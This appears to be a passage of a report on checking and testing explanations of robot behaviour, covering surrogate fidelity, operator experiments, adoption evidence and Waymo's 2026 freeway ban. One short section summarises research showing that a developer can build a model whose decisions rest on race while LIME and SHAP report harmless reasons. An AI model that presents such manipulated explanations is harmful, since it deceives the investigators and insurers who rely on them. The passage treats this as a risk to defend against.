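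Only the middle row fits the conclusion. When the target is nearly straight ahead, the sharpest turn occurs with the obstacle at a medium angle. None of the scores would have revealed this mismatch, because they measure the quality of the attributions and the surrogate, not the sentences written about them. The framework can also use a language model to write the report, and that text needs to be checked against the rules too.

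### When a supplier has something to hide

The tests so far rest on the assumption that errors are accidental, but a developer can also produce them deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a model whose decisions depend entirely on race, for example, while both methods report harmless reasons. A robot supplier would rarely have a reason to do this, but the incentives change after an accident, when the true cause may determine who pays.

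*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use when the provider and the examiner have opposing interests. The paper limits its criticism to such cases, so an engineer debugging the company's own cart can use SHAP without this worry. An insurer or investigator should rely on protected records and on staged events with the real robot, and treat the supplier's attributions as the supplier's own account.

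### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining opaque models when a wrong decision can do serious harm, and wants developers to use readable models from the start.

The central argument is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same as that model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation therefore fails somewhere, and the user does not know where. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is false, which makes it hard to trust any of them.

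An accurate copy can also use different inputs from the original. Models that predict whether someone will reoffend usually use age and criminal record, and in the data Rudin discusses both correlate with race. A copy could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race alone, and a judge relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model had used race. This is the same mistake as in the low-battery example, but with far worse consequences. Rudin adds that an engineer looking for a fault has to examine two models instead of one.

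Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate than interpretable ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. Three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

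The evidence on robots is more mixed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 40,000 small copies of neural policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they did not match them on simulated walking and swimming robots. No kind of policy was best on every task, and none of the copies could solve a video game with 180 state values. However, Saulières describes a method that learns short formulas for continuous commands and outperformed seven neural baselines. Rudin's position therefore looks strong for a cart or a vessel that chooses among a few behaviours using a few named values, and weaker for a robot that walks or steers by camera.

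*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) offers a practical reply: if a system already exists and nobody can get inside it, the only option is to add an explanation afterwards. Most robot buyers are in that position. Rudin also counts a program as a black box if its logic is simple but secret. Some autonomy software probably fits that description, and the best remedy would be for the manufacturer to publish its rules. Until it does, a surrogate that reproduced all of them would be useful to a buyer, even though it would be redundant by Rudin's argument.

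An explanation can leave things out without being false, so the claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far. "With 34% of its battery left, the vessel would have carried on" may be exactly true, although it describes only a tiny part of the policy. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and argues that approximate models can give real understanding without being literally true. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI also highlighted the relevant parts of an X-ray. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse.

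Some designs fall between a readable controller and an opaque one with an explanation added. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* describes an architecture that keeps neural networks for perception but records the evidence, alternatives and reason for every decision. In 500 simulated warehouse decisions, 98.1% of the records were complete enough to reconstruct the choice. The author set the rates at which records failed, so the figure mostly reflects those settings. The records would take up 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day, and only the manufacturer could build in the recording system.

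Rudin proposes that anyone who sells an opaque model should have to report how well a readable one performs. This is the most useful part of her paper for a company that has not yet bought its robots, because the company can ask for that figure in a tender. If the readable model performs equally well, the company has little reason to accept the opaque one.

### Keeping explanations correct after updates

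A surrogate that passes every test can become wrong when the manufacturer updates the robot. Suppose the cart from the first example stopped for people within one metre, and new software extends that to 1.5 metres. The integrator submits the same 1,000 states to the new software, and in ten of them the cart now stops where it used to drive on. The old surrogate gets all ten wrong. Its overall fidelity falls only from 98% to 97%, but its fidelity for stops falls from 60% to 40%, because it now predicts 12 of the 30 stops correctly.

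The integrator should therefore keep a fixed set of test states, including many rare and dangerous ones, and run it after every update. Comparing the old and new software's outputs shows what changed in the robot before anyone looks at the surrogate. A buyer who can't run test queries can drive the robot through the same staged course after each update. Other changes need fewer tests.

| What changed | What to test again |
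|---|---|
| The robot's autonomy software | Everything, including the surrogate driving in simulation |
| The site or its layout | Fidelity for each action, using a log from the new site |
| A sensor | Stability, and the effect of changing that sensor's reading |
| The language model or its prompt | Whether the text matches the reasons behind it |

Between updates, the explanation layer can run the live check suggested for the survey vessels. When the surrogate and the robot disagree, it withholds the explanation and saves the state for the next refit. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* suggests that in safety-critical work an unreliable explanation may be worse than none. In the first example, though, the check would withhold explanations for only 2% of all decisions but 40% of the emergency stops, which operators most want explained. The display could state plain facts instead, such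 as "Stopped. Reason unknown. Nearest object: 0.8 metres."

A rise in the rate of disagreement is also a warning sign. With a fidelity of 98%, the integrator should expect about ten disagreements in 500 decisions. If the decisions were independent, twenty or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A robot's consecutive decisions are rarely independent, so the integrator should set the alarm level from past logs and count stops separately. An alarm may be caused by an unannounced update, a worn sensor or a new kind of pallet. Yin and colleagues include an optional monitoring program in their framework, but it checks for problems in how the surrogate was fitted, such as too few samples or a high training error, and would not detect later changes in the robot.

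This check misses correct predictions made for the wrong reason, so the integrator also has to repeat the tests that change the named inputs, both on a schedule and after updates. The contract should require the manufacturer to announce each new version in advance, and the layer should mark its explanations as unverified until the new version has passed.

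## Testing whether operators do better with explanations

An explanation can prove accurate in every check against the robot and still not help the operator, or even make the operator's decisions worse. To find out, a buyer has to compare operators who receive explanations with operators who don't, in a test where the robot sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers have rarely run such a test with people who supervise robots for a living, so much of the evidence comes from students, people recruited online and related fields such as factory inspection.

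### Setting up a fair comparison

If the wind-farm company is deciding whether to buy an explanation layer for its inspection vessels, the best test participants are its own operators, working through recorded or simulated missions on their normal display. Laypeople are easier to recruit and can sometimes stand in for experts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested an AI aid that helps factory workers find defects in circuit boards. Heatmaps explaining the AI's scores raised the workers' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and people recruited online gained 6.3 points on the same task. But spotting a missing component takes only a few seconds of careful looking, while judging whether a vessel should abandon a survey line requires knowledge of the site and the vessel that laypeople lack.

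The task should also resemble the job. In six of the 17 studies reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants responded to the automation's proposals, such as a suggestion of which vehicle to send. A vessel supervisor often gets no proposal and has to notice that something is wrong, so a test for that job needs long stretches in which nothing happens.

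The company should assign its operators at random to at least three groups:

- One group sees the normal display, with no explanation.
- One group sees a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but adds no information.
- One group sees the real explanation.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) used a placebo of this kind. After a simulated inspection robot failed to reach its destination, the text read "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." Without a placebo group, the company could not tell whether operators improved because of the explanation's content or because any new text made them look at the screen again. A fourth group could see only plain readings, such as the battery level and the distance to the nearest obstacle. If those operators do just as well, the company doesn't need the explanation layer.

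The robot has to make mistakes in the test, because otherwise an operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score. The explanations should sometimes be false too, about as often as they were when checked against the robot. Suppose a faulty sensor reports the battery at 12% and the vessel turns for home. An operator who sees 60% on a second gauge could catch the fault if given the true explanation, "returning because the battery reads 12%", but the false explanation "returning because the survey is complete" would hide it.

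The number of operators the test needs depends on how many wrong decisions each one judges. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in how often operators accept wrong decisions, each group has to judge about 93 wrong decisions. If the vessel is right 80% of the time and each operator judges 40 decisions, eight of those are wrong, so each group needs 12 operators. In practice it needs more, because the same operator's judgments tend to be similar.

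Few companies have that many vessel operators. Each operator could instead work one session with explanations and one without, in varying order, although anything they learned from the explanations would carry over into a later session without them. The company could have the vessel make more mistakes, but operators would then notice that it was unreliable and check it more carefully than they do at work.

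### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Pause a mission just before a decision and ask what the vessel will do | Many next moves are easy to guess, so include some that are not |
| Situation awareness | Pause, hide the display, and ask what the vessel is doing, why, and what comes next | Operators may repeat the explanation from memory without understanding it |
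| Workload | Collect ratings of effort and time pressure, and time responses to a second task such as radio calls | Workload also falls when operators stop checking |
| Time to find a fault | Time operators from the moment the vessel stops to the correct diagnosis | Averages look too good if they leave out people who never find the fault |
| Appropriate reliance | Count accepted right decisions and accepted wrong decisions separately | A single accuracy score combines the two |
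| Trust | Use a questionnaire after the session | Higher trust is only good if the robot deserves it |

Situation awareness questions should cover the operator's surroundings as well as the robot. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared an augmented reality display with a phone in an emulated search-and-rescue task. One probe covered the robot's heading, its next target, and whether the participant had noticed a person walking by. The study did not test explanations, but the last question is worth copying because an operator who is reading an explanation may miss what is happening nearby.

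Appropriate reliance is easier to interpret if operators give their own judgement before they see the robot's decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes schemes that classify cases by whether the first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. If an operator's first judgement was right but their final decision was wrong after wrong advice, the advice misled them. Without the first judgement, the company would also count operators as misled when they would have made the same mistake alone. However, asking for a judgement first can make operators think harder than they normally would, so the company should ask in only some of the sessions.

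Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an aid for avoiding ship collisions in two experiments. In both, participants' trust in the aid correlated only weakly with how often they followed its advice. Answers about trust can also be inconsistent. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured trust with a single question and a longer questionnaire, and excluded 27 of 131 people because their two scores differed by at least two points out of ten.

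*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) estimates trust from the movements of a worker and an industrial robot while they collaborate. This could reveal changes in trust during a shift that a questionnaire at the end would miss. However, even a perfect estimate of trust would not show whether the worker was right to trust the robot.

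### When more correct outcomes cost more

An invented example shows why the company has to count operators' acceptance of right and wrong decisions separately. A robot is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of its right decisions and 30% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 50%, respectively. A needless override costs 1 unit, and a missed error costs 10.

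| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right decisions overridden | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 6 | 10 |
| **Correct outcomes** | **78** | **82** |
| **Average cost per decision** | **0.76** | **1.08** |

With explanations, correct outcomes rise from 78% to 82%, but the expected cost also rises by about 40% because operators let through four more errors in every 100 decisions. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look successful.

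If the robot is right with probability $r$, operators accept right decisions with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and a missed error costs $k$ times a needless override, the expected cost is

$$C = r(1-a) + k(1-r)b$$

With these acceptance rates, the explanations save money only if $k$ is below 2. That could be true of a cart that sometimes takes a slow route, but it is very unlikely for a cart that works near people. The result also depends on how often the robot is right. With $k$ at 10 and the same acceptance rates, the explanations would start to save money once the robot was right more than about 95% of the time. But the rates would probably change, because people check a reliable machine less.

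### Why a popular explanation may not be useful

People can judge whether an explanation is clear and pleasant to read, but not what they would have decided without it. In Zhang and colleagues' 29-person study, for instance, participants' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them.

In Winikoff's experiment, 104 participants read about six decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. In two of the six scenarios, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, but the group with full explanations was less likely than the group with none to believe that the system had acted correctly.

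Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced more trust than no explanation. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower people's confidence. The participants never had to accept or override anything, so the experiment shows only what they believed about the systems, not how well they would have supervised them.

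Studies with experts can have the same weakness. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, recruited 21 people who worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. Each watched three videos of missions in which an operator asked questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" The answers came in three styles, with seven people for each:

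| Style | Example | Understanding of what the vehicles were doing (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix to improve the survey data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.57 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | It is taking a GPS fix to improve the survey data | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several short reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 6.14 | 72% |

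Explanations that gave several short reasons scored significantly higher for understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. The understanding scores are participants' own ratings of how much the explanations helped them. The study did not check whether they understood the vehicle correctly, and it had no group without explanations. The significance tests also appear to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The result is a reasonable starting point for designing a display, but it does not show that the display improves decisions.

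*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis from Heriot-Watt University, evaluates which styles of explanation users prefer for robots that work underwater or inspect pipelines. It concludes that some styles improve situation awareness more than others. A buyer should accept that kind of claim only if the users were also scored on factual questions about the robot.

Even a type of explanation that most people reliably prefer would not suit everyone. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) found in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* that some participants strongly preferred explanations that most people ranked low. Some types of explanation also led people to follow incorrect advice more often than others. A company could let its operators choose among formats, but it should first remove any that make errors harder to catch.

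### Finding the fault after a robot stops

The clearest benefits appear when a robot has failed and someone has to work out why. The first experiment in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* used a simulated robot that carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Seventy novices looked at six failures without any explanation, identified each cause and suggested a solution. They then did the same for 12 more failures, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. These are the four kinds for a robot that could not see an object:

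- The failed action: "Robot could not find the object."
- The failed action and its cause: the object is hidden from view.
- The failed action and the last successful step: the robot finished scanning, but could not find the object.
- All three pieces of information.

People diagnosed faults significantly better when the explanation included the cause than when it left the cause out or when they had no explanation. Including the last successful step also helped compared with no explanation. Explanations that included both worked best, especially for faults inside the robot that the pictures didn't show.

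Robb and colleagues adapted these explanations for a remote inspection robot at a simulated gas station. Their 238 lay participants watched two successful missions and five failures. Before and after reading an explanation, they answered a multiple-choice question about what had happened. Explanations that included the cause improved accuracy significantly more than the placebo did. A history of the robot's actions without the cause made people significantly more confident, but their answers were no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less so.

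That result is a reason for caution with automatically generated summaries of robot logs. A summary such as "I departed from my start point, then slowed to a stop and could not continue" is true and sounds informative, but it does not explain why the robot stopped. An operator who feels sure of the cause after reading it may restart the robot without looking for the fault.

Both experiments probably overstate what a real explanation layer would achieve. Researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the best ones nearly gave participants the answer. None gave the wrong cause, so the experiments do not show whether people would have noticed an incorrect explanation. Neither experiment measured how quickly people found the fault, which matters most when a production line has stopped.

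Robb and colleagues also found that the fullest explanations produced significantly more trust than the placebo, and concluded that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. Whether rebuilding trust is desirable depends on the fault. If the robot stopped because of a low battery, the operator can charge it and reasonably trust it again. If it keeps getting lost, a convincing explanation might only lead the operator to send it out again.

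### When explanations lead people to accept errors

Senoner and colleagues show that similar explanations can reduce over-reliance in one job and possibly increase it in another. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score, and one group also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, with the same kind of AI help.

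| | AI score only | AI score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers: overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, the heatmap helped with both kinds of prediction. Balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and workers spent no longer on each board. The radiologists' overall accuracy also rose, by the 4.7 points that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of explanations. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, which the overall gain doesn't show.

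A likely reason for the difference is that the workers could check the AI more easily than the radiologists could. A worker can look at the marked spot and see that a component is missing. A faint shadow on a lung is still ambiguous after a heatmap has marked it, so the mark may persuade the radiologist without adding evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that supports this explanation, showing that whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

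The figures for wrong predictions come from very few cases, since the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. More participants would have made the averages more precise, but only for the same five mistakes in each experiment. Neither experiment had a placebo, such as a heatmap that marked random areas.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Everyone saw the aid's scores for both vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had taken into account and how much each had changed the scores, so they could notice if it had missed one, such as a thunderstorm.

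The extra detail made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Without it, people with the 65% aid rejected more good advice than people with the 90% aid, and adding it removed that difference. But people with the 90% aid still accepted more bad advice than people with the 65% aid, probably because they had learned that checking was seldom worth the effort. This matters for buyers because a robot good enough to sell is usually right most of the time, so its operators are more likely to resemble the 90% group.

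Some information can make a decision look more certain than it is. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some groups also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more often, even though the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference.

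The message "camera and laser both detect an obstacle" on a robot's display could have the same effect. If heavy spray fools both sensors, their agreement makes the mistake more convincing. On most robots, agreement between sensors is probably some evidence that they are right, so operators would sometimes be right to consider it. It is more worrying that people ignored the conflict, because that is when a supervisor most needs to look closely.

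Two meta-analyses reach different conclusions. Pharmer and colleagues cite one in which making automation more transparent had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. Mishra and colleagues cite another in which explanations added nothing to the benefit of seeing the AI's prediction. The two cover different things, since "transparency" includes showing people the raw data behind the advice, which they can check for themselves, while an explanation may give only reasons in favour of the advice. For a vessel, showing the camera view next to the words "obstacle ahead" may therefore help more than a longer message.

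### Matching detail and timing to the job

Operators who supervise several vehicles at once should get short texts after failures and unexpected changes, with more detail on request. If the cause is still uncertain, the display should briefly list the likely reasons instead of choosing one. In one of Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' videos, the most likely reason changed as new data arrived. This most affected the people who had seen only one reason, perhaps because the system seemed to have switched explanations. Extra detail also has a drawback, since *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) notes that understanding an explanation can take users more time and attention.

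An operator with only seconds to decide whether to intervene needs one fact and a quick way to check it. For example, if the system displays "Turning to avoid a boat 60 metres ahead" beside the live camera view, the operator can check whether the boat is there. Attribution scores, such as those from SHAP and LIME, are a poor choice here. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, finds that data scientists can understand these methods' output, but factory-floor operators can rarely tell from it what to do.

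A maintenance engineer facing a stopped robot can use a longer explanation that gives the failed action, its cause and the last successful step. If the layer cannot identify the cause, it should report that before listing what happened. Otherwise the list could produce the misplaced confidence that Robb and colleagues observed.

Some explanations belong in training rather than on the display. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that their ship-avoidance aid took account of safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. The students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier participants were a separate group and their aid had not considered the navigation rules. Still, a short lesson on what a vessel takes into account is easy to provide and takes no time during a mission.

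A confidence score next to each decision looks less promising. It brought no benefit in Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found the same in a task with uncrewed vehicles.

When a robot is nearly always right, the company has to keep its operators in the habit of checking it. It can stage occasional errors in training and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed. For decisions with serious consequences, it can also hide the robot's choice until the operator has given a judgement. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort, so they would be a nuisance if every small course change triggered them.

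Before the test, the company should also write down how large a rise in accepted errors it would tolerate. With the costs in the invented example, a 10-point rise in accepted right decisions offsets only a four-point rise in accepted wrong ones. If the company sets the limit after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the explanation layer has already met.

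## Judging how far explanations affect industrial adoption

An explanation layer that passes every test with operators can still be a poor purchase if something other than missing explanations kept the robot out of use. Researchers often assume that missing explanations are the obstacle. *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, a page by the Scottish engineering partnership SRPE about the doctoral project behind the survey-vessel surrogate, states without citing evidence that industrial use of autonomous robots is "currently hindered by the lack of transparency".

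The claim that a lack of explanations holds back adoption could mean that buyers refuse robots they can't understand, that operators distrust their robots and needlessly override them or switch them off, or that certifiers won't approve them. Supporting the first version would require evidence of cancelled purchases, the second counts of needless overrides and shutdowns, and the third rejected applications for certification.

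### Where the claim comes from

Hastie, Lohan and colleagues (2018), in *The ORCA Hub*, describe a publicly funded British project to put robots on offshore energy platforms. They call users' confidence and trust key to adoption in remote, hazardous places, and expect explanations to build that trust and keep operators from aborting missions unnecessarily. This is plausible, since an operator on shore can't walk over and look at the robot. But the paper sets out plans for a 3.5-year project, so it has no figures on how many companies had turned robots down or how many missions operators had aborted. It gives more specific reasons why energy companies want robots: low oil prices, the cost of dismantling old platforms and an ageing workforce.

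A more recent version appears in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, by Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) of Siemens and the University of Wuppertal. The paper covers broadly trained models that can control robots across many tasks. It derives eleven requirements, one of them explainability and trust, from 125 works on industrial robotics. It supports the link between explanations and adoption by citing *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics* (Alt, Zahn and colleagues, 2024), which takes the link from a 2020 review of industrial AI that called interpretability tools a "main catalyzer". Neither the 2026 paper nor the 2024 paper presents data from companies that had decided against a robot.

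Alt and colleagues tested an interface for software that uses neural networks to tune settings in a robot's program, such as the speed of a movement. Twelve people, eight AI novices and four AI experts, used it to improve a program for fitting a gear onto the axle of a small motor, then rated the experience from 1 to 5. Both groups found the explanatory texts and default settings useful, but they did not fully understand a feature attribution plot, which showed how much each program setting influenced the network's predictions.

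Everyone used the same interface, so the study can't show what the explanations contributed. The interface also had a simplified mode for beginners, which addresses a lack of skill more than a lack of transparency. Alt and colleagues planned a larger study of 120 people with four versions of the interface, combining high or low explainability with high or low control, which could separate the two effects. It would measure how people perform and what they think of the system, but not whether their employers buy it.

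Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, make a similar argument about machine learning in general: people who cannot verify a model's predictions distrust it and use it less. One of them works for a maker of aerospace parts, so the concern extends beyond universities. However, most people who make this claim also build explanation tools, and several of Alt's co-authors work for the company whose software includes the interface. They may still be right, but a buyer should want independent evidence.

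### What companies name as obstacles

For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah held nine interviews in Germany, France and Italy, with four robot makers and integrators, two applied research institutes and three large manufacturers.

Integration was a common obstacle. One robot maker put its cost at four to five times the price of the robot, so integrating a €30,000 arm would cost another €120,000 to €150,000. Companies also described a shortage of integrators, a lack of technical skills among workers, and 17 to 20 communication protocols. All nine companies wanted robots that are easier to adapt to new products. Reliability was another obstacle. One carmaker needed its robots to run roughly 24 hours a day for at least seven years, and a maker of consumer goods had installed a camera system that broke down after small changes to the parts on the line.

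Explainable AI came up in only one interview, with the same consumer goods company, which was considering it as a future focus while adopting more learned systems. Sanneman and colleagues warn readers not to treat the number of mentions as a measure of importance, and none of their prepared questions asked about transparency. Learned controllers have also spread in the several years since the interviews. Nine interviews are too few to rank the barriers, but they show that most of these companies described their main problems with robots without mentioning explanations.

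Explanations might still affect adoption indirectly by lowering the cost of integration, since part of that cost is finding out why a new line doesn't work. A 10% reduction would save €12,000 on a €120,000 integration, but the interviews contain no estimate of such a saving.

Kube and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, check the papers on 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The table shows the results for six of the eleven requirements.

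| Requirement | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Explainability and trust | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Interaction with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Explainability looks less neglected than safety or cost, but the 21.9% figure overstates the attention it gets, because it counts models that report benchmark scores, which don't help an operator understand why a robot arm has stopped. The figure corresponds to 71 models, and 63 models met a criterion about reporting benchmark performance and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, so at most eight of the 71 can have qualified without it.

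The figures are based on what research papers document and don't measure what buyers demand. They are also probably too low, because in a check on three papers, GPT-5.1 missed 22.6% of the criteria that an expert considered met. Still, factories would not adopt a model that is too slow or cannot meet safety rules, however good its explanations were.

### Robots that companies already use widely

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, an increase of 11%, and the federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026. Installations grew by 20% in China but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Transparency seems unlikely to explain such differences. The federation attributes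 long-term demand to demographic change and better technology, and adds that easier programming and integration are lowering the cost of deployment.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. As Sanneman and colleagues note, most industrial robots handle a limited number of parts and repeat scripted motions. People have little reason to ask why an arm behind a fence makes the same weld every 40 seconds, and when it stops, a fault code usually identifies the cause. The success of these robots is therefore little evidence about whether explanations matter for robots that choose their own actions.

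Warehouse robots are a better comparison because they choose routes and react to obstacles. IFR (2026) reports that companies worldwide bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and that 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. The VDA 5050 interface reveals little about how each robot decides, so many dispatchers probably work without knowing why a robot acted as it did. This is usually acceptable, because if one cart takes an odd detour, a pallet arrives late and the dispatcher can send another cart.

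A robot that sells well without explanations might have sold even better with them. To find out, a manufacturer could offer the same robot with and without an explanation layer, at the same price, and compare how many companies order each. Researchers could also interview companies that tested a robot and then rejected it, which would cost less.

### When operators distrust a robot

The evidence about operators is somewhat better. *Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), from the Austrian research centre Pro2Future, describes how the adaptive behaviour of cobots, robots built to work near people, can cause uncertainty and mistrust. In a later study, presented in Pro2Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026), people thought aloud while assembling a bicycle with a cobot, and researchers interviewed them about what they needed explained. Such studies can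 identify when people get confused, but they don't show how often confusion leads anyone to switch the robot off.

In the most relevant experiment, by Gegoff and colleagues, people rejected more good advice from a less reliable aid until they could see what the aid had taken into account. This supports the ORCA Hub's expectation that explanations will reduce unnecessary aborts, although the experiment took place in a simulation with no real vehicle at risk.

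Other worries do not come from a lack of explanation. Companies interviewed by Sanneman and colleagues reported workers who feared being close to robots, disliked the pace the robots set, or worried that sensor data would be used to track their mistakes. Explaining a robot's movements does not change the pace of work. Kube and colleagues also cite research in which a robot's limited sensing and flexibility reduced workers' trust, a problem that calls for improving the robot itself.

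Before paying for a system that provides explanations, a company can review a month of overrides and aborts at its own site and count how many were needless. If only two of 40 aborts were needless, explanations can improve very little. If 15 were needless, a trial is worthwhile, provided it also counts the aborts that operators should have made but didn't.

### Approving a controller that nobody can read

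The version of the claim about certifiers is the most convincing of the three, but it applies to fewer robots than its supporters suggest. Kube and colleagues reviewed one work that attributes the limited use of learned perception models in risky settings to the difficulty of understanding and trusting their output. The consumer goods company in Sanneman and colleagues' study also expected explainable AI to help certify the safety of systems that rely on cameras and deep learning.

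How far explanations affect adoption depends largely on whether the opaque program itself keeps people safe. An engineer can put a neural network in charge of a robot's movements and add a separate laser scanner that stops the arm whenever a person comes close. The certifier can then concentrate on the scanner, the stopping distance and the application as a whole. Kube and colleagues recommend safety checks like this, which work independently of the main model.

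Many of the obstacles in this area are physical, and explanations would not remove them. One manufacturer in the interviews used collaborative arms almost exclusively, yet kept all of them behind Plexiglass because they handled parts with sharp edges. Several companies called collaborative robots "slow-motion robotics" because safety standards limit their speed and force near people.

The case is different if a learned camera system replaces the fence and has to detect people by itself. The certifier then needs to know how often it misses someone. If it misses nobody in $n$ independent trials, its true miss rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

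$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 trials without a miss. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions in the test.

Explanations can improve such a test. If attribution shows that the camera system detects people mainly by their high-visibility vests, the tester knows to try people without vests. Whether the system is acceptable would still depend on the test results, not the attribution. Because the attribution may be unfaithful, a reassuring one is no reason to leave a test out.

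### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, shows how far a company can get by relying on its safety record. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that it has used this record in earlier disputes. Waymo does not make industrial robots, but whether a safety record is enough is debated at least as publicly for its taxis as for any factory robot.

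The limits of that approach became clear on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

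Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City rides continued. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. As of 18 November, the department had given no timeline.

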